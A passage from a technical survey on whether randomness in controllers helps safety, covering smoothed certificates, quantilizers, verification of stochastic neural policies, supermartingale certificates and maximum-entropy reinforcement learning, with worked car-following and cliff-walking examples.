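However, the noise degrades the controller's observations all the time, even if nobody ever attacks. A larger $\sigma$ reduces $B/\sigma$ but usually lowers $p$ too. Suppose an attacker can shift the car's gap reading by half a metre at each of fifty steps. Then $B$ is $0.5\sqrt{50}$, or about 3.5 metres, and the noise needs a standard deviation of about 3.5 metres if the success rate is to fall no further than from 99 to 91 per cent. In the earlier example, the gap at which the car could coast was two metres longer than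 the gap at which it had to brake fully. With this much noise, the car would have to stay much further back to succeed 99 per cent of the time even without an attack.

Longer runs make this worse. At 500 steps the same attack has a size of 11 metres. Kumar and colleagues could not produce a useful certificate for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, for the same reason. The formula allows for an early attack that ruins all later rewards, whereas in Pong each point is almost independent of the last.

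Later researchers have improved the certificates. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the mean return directly by optimisation rather than through thresholds. For two common types of learning algorithm, *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports much higher guaranteed rewards than earlier smoothed controllers achieved. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) replaces the plain average with an exponential utility, which can give bad runs extra weight.

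A controller can use noise without acting randomly. It can run its network on many noisy copies of one observation and take the action that most of them lead to. If it could average over the noise exactly, it would be deterministic, and no attack below a certain size could change its action. For example, when 98 per cent of the noisy copies lead to braking, the car brakes under any change to that observation smaller than about $2\sigma$. CROP, a certification framework by Wu and colleagues, includes step-by-step certificates based on similar averaging. In practice the controller must estimate the average from a limited number of copies, but it can stay deterministic by fixing their noise in advance, as Lucas and colleagues did with their image classifiers. However, Kumar and colleagues point out that if a step-by-step certificate fails at even one step, it may give no useful bound on the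 whole run.

### Quantilizers

Sometimes the flaw is in the score that the controller tries to maximise. A planner that searches a simulator for the fastest manoeuvre may find one that is fast only because of a simulator error and would be dangerous on a real road. Jessica Taylor's 2016 workshop paper *Quantilizers* proposes a planner that searches less hard.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ that the designer trusts, such as the distribution of manoeuvres human drivers make. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base probability, and samples from those actions in their original proportions. When $q = 1$, it imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that considers only actions to which $\gamma$ gives some probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an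 exact formula for quantilizers that also handles ties.

Keeping a fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most $1/q$. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution and $c$ is any cost that is never negative, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a$$

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

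This is an expected-cost guarantee, and the designer does not need to know $c$. It covers any harm that is rare under the base, including harms nobody thought to put in the score.

Suppose a base contains 10,000 equally likely manoeuvres, one of which causes a crash and, because of a simulator error, also gets the highest score. A maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ draws at random from the top 100, so it crashes 1% of the time, which is the most the bound allows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. A random pick is probably fine, but a strong enough search for the "best" apple by a faulty measure may find only bad ones.

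This is the clearest case of a guarantee that needs randomness, because a different deterministic rule would not help. A planner that always took the tenth-best manoeuvre would be safe in this example, but it would crash every time if the dangerous manoeuvre ranked tenth. When the cost is unknown, the smallest factor that can replace $1/q$ is the largest value of $Q(a)/\gamma(a)$. This value is 10,000 for any fixed choice among 10,000 equally likely manoeuvres, and infinite for an action outside the base.

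A manufacturer could still make the draw in advance and install the same manoeuvre in every car. The expected number of crashes would be the same, but there would be a 1 per cent chance that every car crashes, instead of a near certainty that about 1 per cent of them do.

A planner can also approximate a quantilizer easily by drawing 100 manoeuvres from the base and taking the one with the highest score. No action is then more than 100 times as likely as in the base, so the bound is the same as for $q = 0.01$.

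A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe its base distribution is, and the risk it allows is always somewhat higher than the base's. If human drivers crash on one trip in a million, a quantilizer based on their driving with $q = 0.01$ may crash on one in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, and driving records are less trustworthy than they look. People overtake when they can see that the road is clear, so a planner that copies how often they overtake without knowing whether the road is clear could be far more dangerous than they are.

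Repeated choices weaken the bound quickly. If the planner quantilizes separately at each step, the factors multiply, and even with $q = 0.9$ the factor for fifty steps is $0.9^{-50}$, or about 194. The planner should therefore rank and draw whole plans, which requires a trusted distribution over them.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts the idea to agents whose reward signal may be wrong. The designer has to set the threshold for a good enough reward, and the paper leaves open whether an agent could adjust it while learning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more sceptical. It predicts that limiting optimisation in this way would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure, because the limit holds back good plans as much as bad ones.

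### The objection that these are only averages

None of these methods gives a sure guarantee for a whole run. No other use of randomness could make one possible either, because some deterministic controller could always give the same guarantee. For example, a quantilizer's bound on harm reaches zero only if its base distribution never causes harm, and in that case a maximiser restricted to that distribution's actions is safe too.

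The bounds are also far from the target of 1.4 failures per billion trips for the fleet of a million cars described earlier. Even if the controller never failed in training and the posterior equalled the prior, the tighter PAC-Bayes bound would need more than ten billion training environments to reach that rate with 95 per cent confidence. Simply testing a fixed controller would need about a fifth as many.

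The best answer to the objection is that these bounds cover hazards that nobody has a model for. Reachability analysis needs equations for the plant and limits on its surroundings, but no engineer can specify every camera image a drone might capture in an unfamiliar forest. PAC-Bayes needs only examples, and a quantilizer doesn't even need a description of the harm.

An engineer can also combine such a bound with a deterministic guarantee. Every controller in Boroujeni and colleagues' distribution keeps the plant stable by construction, meaning disturbances of finite total energy cannot make the state or the commands grow without limit. The PAC-Bayes bound limits the average cost, which includes collisions. The stability proof requires a known plant model and does not cover Gaussian noise that never stops.

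A quantilizer can also be restricted to actions that a shield allows. If those actions make up 80 per cent of the base distribution's probability, the harms that the shield covers cannot occur, and the factor for all other harms at $q = 0.01$ rises from 100 to 125. Smoothing is harder to combine with a shield, because an attacker who falsifies the controller's observations will also mislead a shield that uses the same sensors.

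## How much harder a random controller is to verify

Verification programs for neural controllers usually work on whole regions of states, such as all gaps from 26 to 27 metres at closing speeds from 19 to 20 metres per second. For each region, the program works out what the controller might do anywhere inside it, and then where the system could be one step later. Both calculations take more computation when the controller is random. Few studies have measured how much more, and most of those changed other things at the same time.

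### From one action to a range of probabilities

If a deterministic controller has a single continuous output, such as brake pressure, the verifier needs only the lowest and highest output over the region. If the controller picks the highest-scoring action from a list, the verifier must determine which action that is. Suppose that across a region the braking score stays between 4 and 6, the coasting score between 0 and 2, and the accelerating score between −2 and 0. Braking always scores highest, so the verifier has one action to follow. It has to follow more than one only if the highest-scoring action changes within the region.

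Marzari and colleagues note that checking even a single decision of a network is NP-hard, and that the time exact methods take can grow exponentially with the network's size. A common method is mixed-integer programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a quantity subject to linear constraints. It uses a yes-or-no variable for each neuron, as in the proofs for certified boxes of weights.

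A controller that samples from a softmax over the same scores needs more work. The verifier has to bound the probability of every action, and softmax is not linear. One solution is to find the lowest score $\underline z_a$ and the highest score $\overline z_a$ of each action $a$ by mixed-integer programming, and then combine them:

$$\frac{e^{\underline z_a}}{e^{\underline z_a} + \sum_{b \ne a} e^{\overline z_b}} \;\le\; \pi(a \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{e^{\overline z_a}}{e^{\overline z_a} + \sum_{b \ne a} e^{\underline z_b}}$$

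In the example, braking has a probability between 87 and 99.7 per cent, coasting between 0.2 and 12 per cent, and accelerating between 0.03 and 1.8 per cent. The upper bound for accelerating is more than 50 times the lower bound. This range is probably too wide, because the formula combines the highest accelerating score with the lowest braking score, and the two may occur in different states.

The verifier also has to follow all three actions at each step, since none has probability zero. This gives 2,187 possible action sequences over seven steps and about 3.5 billion over twenty. Merging overlapping regions keeps the actual number far below this, but a deterministic controller avoids most of the branching.

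### Verification with interval probabilities

Bacci and Parker built a verifier for random policies in 2022. It produces an interval Markov decision process, in which transition probabilities are ranges instead of exact numbers. Each state of this model stands for a region of the real system's states, and each range covers every probability the policy assigns to an action within that region.

The verifier then works backwards from the last step to find the highest failure probability that the ranges allow. Let $F_k(R)$ be that probability from region $R$ at step $k$, and let $R_a$ be the region that action $a$ leads to. $F_k(R)$ is 1 if $R$ contains an unsafe state. Otherwise

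$$F_k(R) = \max_{p}\ \sum_a p_a\, F_{k+1}(R_a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad l_a \le p_a \le u_a, \quad \sum_a p_a = 1$$

where $l_a$ and $u_a$ are the lower and upper limits on the probability of action $a$. To find the maximum, the verifier gives every action its lowest allowed probability and then hands out the rest, starting with the most dangerous action.

Wide ranges make the verifier's bound on the crash rate pessimistic. In an example where accelerating at any one of seven steps causes a crash, a car with scores of exactly 5, 1 and −1 accelerates with probability 0.24 per cent at each step and crashes in 1.7 per cent of runs. If the verifier can only establish that the probability at each step is at most 1.8 per cent, its bound on the crash rate is 12 per cent.

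The remedy is to split the region. If the scores vary roughly linearly, cutting each side of the region into four makes the score ranges four times narrower. In the middle of the region, the upper limit on accelerating then drops to 0.4 per cent and the bound on crashes to 2.8 per cent. But the verifier now has to check 16 regions with two state variables, and 256 with four. Bacci and Parker's verifier keeps splitting until no action's probability range is wider than a chosen limit, and it samples the policy to decide where to cut. In a toy example in Edoardo Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021), the number of regions grows exponentially as this limit shrinks.

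Bacci and Parker tested the method on small networks, with two layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and allowed three hours for each analysis. They looked 20 steps ahead for a bouncing ball that the controller has to keep in motion, 7 steps ahead for adaptive cruise control and 6 for an inverted pendulum. None of these plants had noise, so all the randomness came from the controller.

For cruise control, the upper bound on the probability of failure ranged from 0.62, which took 29 minutes to compute, to 0.031, which took 152 minutes. The researchers varied the shape of the regions, the limit on the probability ranges and the way the verifier reused earlier regions. About five times as much computing time made the bound 20 times tighter. A 3.1 per cent chance of failure over seven steps would still be far too high for a real car, though the true probability could be much lower than the bound.

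The method proved one random policy safe, for the ball over 20 steps, but this does not show that random policies are easy to prove safe. Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so if the failure bound is exactly zero rather than a small number rounded down, no sequence of actions could have led to a failure within 20 steps, and any other controller would have been safe too. In a version of this task that the same group used in 2021, 20 steps last two seconds, and a ball dropped from 7 metres takes 1.2 seconds just to reach the ground.

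### The same group's results for deterministic policies

A year earlier, in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) verified deterministic policies for unlimited time. They trained networks of the same size with the same algorithm, which learns by sampling actions, but the verified controller always took the highest-scoring action. Their verifier computes reachable sets until it finds an invariant set.

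Verification proved all 11 ball controllers safe, in 40 to 47 seconds on average, and 20 of 22 cruise controllers, in 171 seconds on average. Verifying the random cruise controller took 10 to 53 times as long to produce a bound over seven steps.

These ratios do not show how much harder randomness makes verification, because too much else differs between the studies. They used different starting regions, and the earlier verifier only had to show that a crash was impossible, while the later one had to quantify its probability. The 2021 averages also leave out controllers that the verifier could not prove safe within its 300-second limit. The researchers had screened the cruise controllers in simulation with random exploration turned off, so the ones that reached the verifier were already likely to be safe.

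The choice of region shape also mattered a great deal, so a person who understands the plant can make a bigger difference than a faster solver. When Bacci and colleagues described the cruise control states with rectangles, the computed regions grew until they included a crash. Octagons tracked the gap between the cars and avoided this, but the verifier never found an invariant set, because both cars keep moving forward and their positions never repeat. The proofs succeeded with a shape designed by hand, which tracks the distance between the cars and ignores their positions on the road.

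The number of cruise controllers proved safe also fell from 20 of 22 to 5 when the verification allowed for small sensor errors, of up to 0.05 metres in distance and 0.05 metres per second in speed. Some of the other 17 may still be safe, but deterministic controllers can be hard to verify too.

The comparison does show a difference in the kind of guarantee available. By the argument from support, no improvement in verification software could produce an unlimited-time proof for the random cruise controller, because enough accelerations in a row end in a collision.

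### One network checked with and without sampling

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, made a much cleaner comparison. They trained a policy for each of three simple games and checked it twice, once with the policy sampling its actions from the network's probabilities and once with it always taking the most likely action. The network, the game and the property were the same in both checks.

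Their method handles only finitely many states and actions, which makes it simpler than Bacci and Parker's. It starts from the initial state, asks the network for its action probabilities and adds every state that could come next. If $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, the combined probability of that move is

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

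In their example, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 in a state where "up" leads to a certain neighbour with probability 0.2, so the move has a probability of 0.06. Once the method has covered every state the policy can reach, the program Storm calculates the probability of the event in question. The method doesn't analyse the network's internals, so the network's size hardly matters. One of their networks had 1,024 neurons, far more than the reachability methods above can handle.

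| Property checked | States: likeliest action | States: sampled | Seconds: likeliest action | Seconds: sampled | Probability: likeliest action | Probability: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 123 | 496 | 2.5 | 11 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Freeway: turns back | 21 | 272 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 8,192 | 40,960 | 146 | 1,313 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 625 | 15,625 | 1.5 | 1,325 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

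Sampling increased the number of states by a factor of 4 to 25. It made the analysis 4 to 12 times slower in three of the four checks and almost 900 times slower in the fourth.

Gross and Spieker also ran Storm on each game without any policy, allowing every action in every state. In all four cases, this produced exactly as many states as the sampled policy did. The trained policies therefore ruled out no states when they sampled their actions, and training had changed only how likely each state was. Always taking the most likely action instead kept the system out of most of the states.

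Storm took no more than two seconds for any of the checks without a policy, so most of the extra time was probably spent querying the network in each state and assembling the results. Better software could reduce that time, but it would not remove the extra states.

Engineers cannot avoid the extra verification work by checking only the most likely action and then deploying the sampled policy. In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, the deterministic version never collides, but the sampled version is certain to collide eventually. In the other three checks, both versions had the same probability to the precision reported, so the shortcut can be harmless, but engineers cannot tell when without doing the full check.

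This seems to be the closest any published work comes to varying only the controller's randomness. It covers only three small games, and it compares full sampling with none. No study appears to increase the randomness gradually, for example by widening a Gaussian or flattening a softmax, and record how the difficulty of verification changes. No study appears to repeat the on-off comparison for continuous states either, where the verifier would need probability ranges. Bacci's thesis might have been a natural place for these experiments, but it treats noisy sensors, faulty actuators and random policies as three separate problems with a different algorithm for each.

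More recent work has not filled the gap. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also combines the policy's probabilities with the plant's in a single model and checks it with Storm, but for policies that run on quantum computers. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues sorts verification methods by paradigm, time span and strength of guarantee, but not by whether the policy is random. It also finds no standard benchmarks for safety over many steps, so results from different groups are hard to compare.

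### When the plant is already noisy

An engineer with a noisy plant might object that most of this extra work is unavoidable. The verifier must already follow several outcomes and calculate probabilities to account for wind gusts and failing actuators, so the controller's own randomness should add little.

Good evidence supports part of this objection. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) verified deterministic policies in random plants over an unlimited time horizon. The tasks include stacking blocks that may drop onto the table and driving a truck that may lose packages when it carries more than one. The verifier groups states by simple conditions, such as whether $x + y \le 1$, and adds conditions until the groups are fine enough to determine whether the failure probability is below a limit.

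Building the probabilistic model took only slightly longer than building an older version that ignores the probabilities and treats every outcome as possible. This is probably because each action has only a few possible outcomes, and building the older version also requires exploring all of them.

A random controller is harder to verify when its policy appears unsafe in the model. To disprove a guarantee that the policy never reaches an unsafe state, the verifier needs only one path from a start state to an unsafe one. To show that the failure probability exceeds 20 per cent, it may need thousands of paths whose probabilities add up to more than that. It must also confirm that the policy would really follow each path and that all the paths can begin in the same state. In 8 of 32 test cases, the set of paths grew beyond 10,000, and 6 of those cases ran out of time or memory. The verifier finished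 16 of the 32 cases within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The test cases used networks with two layers of 16 to 64 neurons.

A noisy plant therefore makes verification hard even when the controller is deterministic, and noise in the controller adds to the difficulty. Gross and Spieker's games have random elements too. Their deterministic Freeway policy crosses the road only 70 per cent of the time, which must be due to randomness in the game. Sampling the policy's actions still quadrupled the number of states in that check.

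The verifier also needs to know less about the network when the noise is in the actuators than when it is in the policy. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) analyses deterministic policies with unreliable actuators, where a command might, for instance, have a fixed probability of failing or running twice. The engineer writes these probabilities into the model, and they are the same in every state, so an ordinary Markov decision process with exact probabilities is enough. The verifier only has to find out which action the network selects. With a softmax policy, the probabilities come from the network and change from state to state, which is why Bacci and Parker needed ranges of probabilities two years later.

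This advantage disappears when the plant has continuous noise. The chance that a gust pushes a car from one region into another depends on the car's position within the first region, so the chance for the whole region is a range even if the engineer knows the wind's distribution exactly. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses an interval Markov decision process for this kind of plant. A random controller then needs no new type of model, but it still widens the ranges and adds branches.

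### Certificates that average over the noise

Some methods avoid branching over time altogether. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. A supermartingale certificate is a function $V$ of the state, never negative, that behaves in this way until the system reaches some target region. For a deterministic controller $\pi$, the condition is

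$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[V(f(x, \pi(x), w))\big] \le V(x)$$

in every state outside the target. A classic inequality then limits the chance that $V$ ever climbs to a value $\lambda$ before the system reaches the target:

$$\Pr(V \text{ reaches } \lambda) \le \frac{V(x_0)}{\lambda}$$

If $V$ is at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state, this bound also limits the probability of failure, however many steps the system takes. The verifier checks the condition once for each region and doesn't have to list sequences of actions. Vinzent and colleagues cite two 2023 papers in which Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues trained controllers with guarantees of this general kind for plants with random disturbances.

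In the lane example, where each step halves the error and crosswinds add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, let $V = x^2$. The expected next value is $0.25x^2 + 0.04$, which is no higher than $x^2$ when the car is at least 0.231 metres from the centre. So a car that starts half a metre off centre has at most a 25 per cent chance of leaving its lane before it gets back to within 0.231 metres of the centre.

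For a random controller, the expectation also covers the action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[V(f(x, u, w))\big] \le V(x)$$

The effect on verification depends on the noise. If the controller adds Gaussian noise of the same size as the wind's, the 0.04 becomes 0.08 and the calculation is otherwise identical. The guarantee is weaker, because it now covers the car only until it is within 0.327 metres of the centre. But the proof is no harder, so in this case the objection about noisy plants is right about the work of verification.

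With a softmax controller, the outer expectation is a sum over actions, weighted by probabilities that the verifier has to bound:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \mathbb{E}_w\big[V(f(x, a, w))\big] \le V(x)$$

Rough bounds may be enough. Suppose braking or coasting reduces the expected value of $V$ by at least a tenth, while accelerating can triple it. The condition then holds whenever the probability of accelerating is below about 4.8 per cent. In the region with the wide score ranges, that probability was at most 1.8 per cent, so the verifier would not have to split the region. Near a decision boundary, where the network might accelerate a third of the time, the condition would fail and the engineer would need a different $V$ or a different controller.

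If the condition holds for each action separately, the verifier can ignore the probabilities. But then, as with a shield, every controller that chooses among those actions has the same guarantee, and the proof doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

For more complicated plants, the verifier usually cannot calculate the expectation exactly. It can instead divide the range of the noise into cells and use the worst value of $V$ in each. With ten cells per dimension, a plant with two independent sources of noise needs 100 cells for every region of states. If the controller adds its own noise to a single command, the number rises to 1,000, unless that noise adds directly to the plant's, as in the lane example. A robot arm with the same two sources of plant noise and separate controller noise on six joints would need 100 million.

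## Whether robustness needs randomness at run time or only in training

In cliff walking, an exercise from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learns from noise to keep its distance from danger, and it still does so after the noise is gone. The agent crosses a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. During training, the agent slips on one step in ten and moves in a random direction.

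The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, while a route one row further from the edge takes 15. A slip can go in any of four directions, so about 2.5 per cent of steps are slips towards the cliff. Such a slip makes the agent fall if it is on the edge, but an agent one row away can still step back. If we count only the slips towards the cliff, the two routes compare as follows.

| | Route along the edge | Route one row out |
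|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | 13 | 15 |
| Crossings with a fall, slips on | 22% | 0.6% |
| Crossings with a fall, slips off | 0% | 0% |

An agent that has learned the outer route still takes it after the engineer ends training and switches off the slips, because the margin is part of the learned rule. The agent doesn't need slips at run time to keep the margin, and they would only add falls.

Without slips or any other disturbance, the margin adds two steps and has no benefit. It helps when something else pushes the agent, such as a gust of wind that the designer did not expect. Gusts as frequent as the slips would cause falls at the same rates, 22 per cent on the edge and 0.6 per cent on the outer route. If at most one gust can strike during a crossing, the deterministic agent on the outer route is guaranteed not to fall, but the one on the edge is not.

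Noise in training does not always produce the margin. Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, that both estimate the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, each method moves its estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

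Here $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, including any slip. Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow, so its estimates leave out future slips. It learns the route along the edge, even though the agent keeps falling off during training. Sarsa learns a longer route away from the edge. But if the slips fade out while training continues, Sarsa also comes to learn the edge route, so to keep the longer one the engineer has to stop the learning before removing the slips.

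An engineer could also get a margin without the agent's own slips, by adding gusts to the simulator or penalizing squares next to the cliff. To show that a controller needs randomness at run time, an experiment would have to run the same trained network with and without its noise. Most of the evidence for random controllers compares networks that also differ in how they were trained.

### The entropy bonus

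Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is the main theoretical argument for leaving the noise on. It gives the controller a bonus for spreading out its actions, measured by the entropy of the policy:

$$\mathcal H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

A deterministic policy has zero entropy. With three actions, the maximum entropy is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The car-following controller that brakes 98 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.11. Training maximises the expected total of the reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy, where the designer chooses $\alpha$.

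Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that a policy trained this way keeps a guaranteed level of expected reward when the plant changes. Let $p$ be the transition probabilities in training and $\tilde p$ those in the changed plant. With finitely many states and actions, their measure of the change over a run of $T$ steps is

$$d(p,\tilde p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \sum_{a}\sum_{s'} \frac{p(s' \mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t,a)}$$

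The guarantee covers a "robust set" of plants, those for which the average of $d$ is at most a limit $\epsilon$. Eysenbach and Levine prove that, for a finite number of actions, $\epsilon$ is at least the policy's total entropy over the run. A larger $\alpha$ therefore gives a larger guaranteed limit.

Because $d$ is not zero when the plant is unchanged, $\epsilon$ is not the radius of a ball around the training plant. If there are three actions and each leads to exactly one next state, setting $\tilde p = p$ gives $\ln 3$ for every step. For this unchanged plant, the paper's formula for the limit $\epsilon$ equals the policy's entropy, which reaches $\ln 3$ only if the policy picks all three actions equally often. By these formulas, the robust set of the car-following controller would not include even the plant it trained on. The entropy is therefore a poor guide to how strong a gust a particular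 controller can withstand.

The theorem also requires a change to the reward. To earn a reward $r$ reliably in all the plants in the set, the controller has to train on a pessimistic version of it:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\ln r(s,a) + \mathcal H[s' \mid s,a]$$

The logarithm favours steady rewards. A run that alternates between rewards of 100 and 1 averages 50.5 per step, compared with 20 for a run that always earns 20. But the average logarithm is 2.3 for the first and 3.0 for the second, so the steady run scores higher under the pessimistic reward. A designer could also train a deterministic controller on the logarithm, so part of the caution in this theorem comes from the logarithm rather than from random actions.

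The second term is the entropy of the plant's next state. It rewards the controller for reaching states where the plant itself is unpredictable, on the reasoning that an adversary can exploit them less easily. A car designer might well want the controller to avoid such states. If the plant is equally noisy everywhere, the term is constant and drops out. Otherwise, the engineer needs a good model of the plant to compute it. Eysenbach and Levine state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

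Their guarantee is for the expected reward of a policy that samples its actions, and it does not extend to the same policy with the noise off. It also does not prove that deterministic controllers are fragile. When the entropy is zero, the lower limit on $\epsilon$ is also zero, so this argument cannot establish whether the controller is robust.

### A new obstacle on the old route

In the best-known experiment in the same paper, a simulated robot arm learns to push a puck to a goal. After training, Eysenbach and Levine put an obstacle in the way. A deterministic controller, trained with the TD3 algorithm, always pushed the puck along the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. A random controller, trained with soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm, had learned many routes and often avoided the obstacle.

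The two controllers differ in both how they trained and how they act, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Running the soft actor-critic policy without its noise on the same obstacle would separate the two effects.

Suppose there are ten equally good routes and an obstacle blocks three of them. A controller that picks a route at random succeeds 70 per cent of the time wherever the obstacle is, while a controller with one fixed route always succeeds or always fails, depending on whether the obstacle blocks it. If the obstacle is placed at random, both succeed 70 per cent of the time on average. Picking at random helps only if the obstacle is more likely to block the fixed route than the others, as it was in this experiment and would be against an opponent who has studied the controller. Even then, the random controller collides in three runs out of ten. A controller that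 could detect the obstacle would avoid it without any randomness.

If the robot can try again after a harmless failure, varying its attempts helps, as it did in the smoke-filled corridor. Remembering past attempts again works better, since the robot then needs at most four.

Some of the paper's other tests look more like cliff walking. In one, the researchers moved the puck without warning after 20 steps. All the controllers coped when the puck was left alone, but only the one trained with the largest $\alpha$ coped with large displacements. Choosing among routes at the start helps little here, because the controller has to recover from a position it would not normally reach. A plausible explanation is that noise had taken the largest-$\alpha$ controller to many such positions in training. If so, it would keep the benefit with the noise switched off at run time.

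In another test, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimiser searched for the worst place to move the hole to. Both kinds of controller succeeded nearly every time after small moves and neither did after large ones, but only the maximum-entropy controller could handle moves of 1.5 and 2 centimetres. Anyone making a safety case for that controller would need to know how large a move it can tolerate.

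The researchers also tested whether ordinary noise would work as well. In a navigation task with costly regions to avoid, they added independent Gaussian noise to the deterministic controller's actions. The noise got the controller around a new obstacle but also led it into the costly regions. The maximum-entropy controller acted almost deterministically near those regions and more randomly once it was past them. If a controller acts randomly, the amount of noise should therefore depend on the state. The network learned this behavior without the proof that a shield would provide.

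### A random head and a deterministic head

More direct evidence for randomness at run time comes from controllers that learn from recordings. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a network on recorded runs of simulated robots. The network takes the recent states and actions, the target for remaining reward and the limit on remaining cost, and produces the next action. They built one version whose final layer outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions and another whose final layer outputs a single action.

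The robots incur cost when they leave a permitted area or, in some tasks, exceed a speed limit. The cost limit is 10 units per run, and the table gives average costs divided by that limit, so a value above 1 breaks the constraint.

| Task | Random head | Deterministic head |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| Car-Circle | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| Car-Run | 0.45 | 17.53 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.88 | 1.00 |
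| Drone-Run | 0.58 | 1.36 |
| Average | 0.72 | 4.55 |
| Average without Car-Run | 0.79 | 1.30 |

A single task, Car-Run, accounts for most of the gap. The deterministic controller's cost there was about 175 in runs of 200 steps, so it must have been breaking a rule almost all the time. In the other four tasks its cost was higher by much less, but still by enough to put its average over the limit while the other controller's stayed within it. The deterministic controller also earned slightly more reward, 86 against 83 on a scale where 100 is the best recorded run, so part of the gap may be because it learned to trade higher cost for higher reward.

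The two versions also trained differently. The random head learns by making the recorded actions as likely as possible, with a small entropy bonus. For a single action $a$ and a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the quantity to minimise, apart from that bonus, is

$$-\ln \pi(a) = \frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma + \text{constant}$$

A deterministic head has no $\sigma$ and is usually trained to minimise the squared error $(a-\mu)^2$ alone. With the random head, an error of 0.1 contributes 0.5 to the first term if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but only 0.005 if $\sigma$ is 1. Where the recordings show different actions in similar situations, the network can raise $\sigma$, which gives those moments much less influence on the rest of its training. The two heads can therefore learn quite different means.

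The Car-Run result suggests that the two heads learned different average behaviour in training. If both had learned the same average behaviour, with the car slightly too fast or slightly outside its boundary, symmetrical noise would have brought it back within the rules on at most about half of the steps. The random head would then still have had a cost of around 100 per run, but its actual cost was between 4 and 5. This is only an inference from two averages, but it suggests that training was the main cause of the difference in the task that matters most.

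Liu and colleagues suspect another cause, which is that a network can misjudge actions that never appear in its recordings. In their example, three actions earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The first two are safe. The third has a safety penalty of 10 but is missing from the data, so the network wrongly rates it as the best choice. A deterministic controller always chooses it and incurs a penalty of 10. A random controller that picks each action in proportion to its reward chooses it half the time and incurs an average penalty of 5.

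If the network instead ranks a safe action first and a dangerous one lower, the deterministic controller incurs no penalty, while the random one sometimes incurs a penalty of 10. Whether sampling helps or does harm depends on whether the network's first choice is worse or better than its other choices. In the original example, a controller that avoids actions missing from the data would incur no penalty, whether it was random or not.

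Removing the entropy bonus raised the average cost only from 0.72 to 0.74, so the bonus had almost no effect on cost. The average rose to 1.54 without the step that teaches the network what to do when the user asks for more reward than the cost limit allows. A simple imitator trained only on the safe recordings had an average cost of 0.39, lower than either head, but it earned only 71 points of reward.

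The published procedure draws an action from the Gaussian at every step, so the good results are for a controller that acts at random. The comparison lacks a third column for the random head run at its mean. Each figure is an average over 60 simulated runs, so it is evidence only about expected cost.

### What changes when the noise goes off

Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues, who introduced soft actor-critic in 2018, reported that their policies often got higher rewards when they used the mean action instead of sampling one. In Gross and Spieker's climbing game, taking the most likely action eliminated all collisions.

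For policies that must meet a cost budget, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* includes a bound on the change. Let $J_{\text{on}}$ be the expected cost with noise and $J_{\text{off}}$ the expected cost without. Then

$$|J_{\text{off}} - J_{\text{on}}| \le L\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

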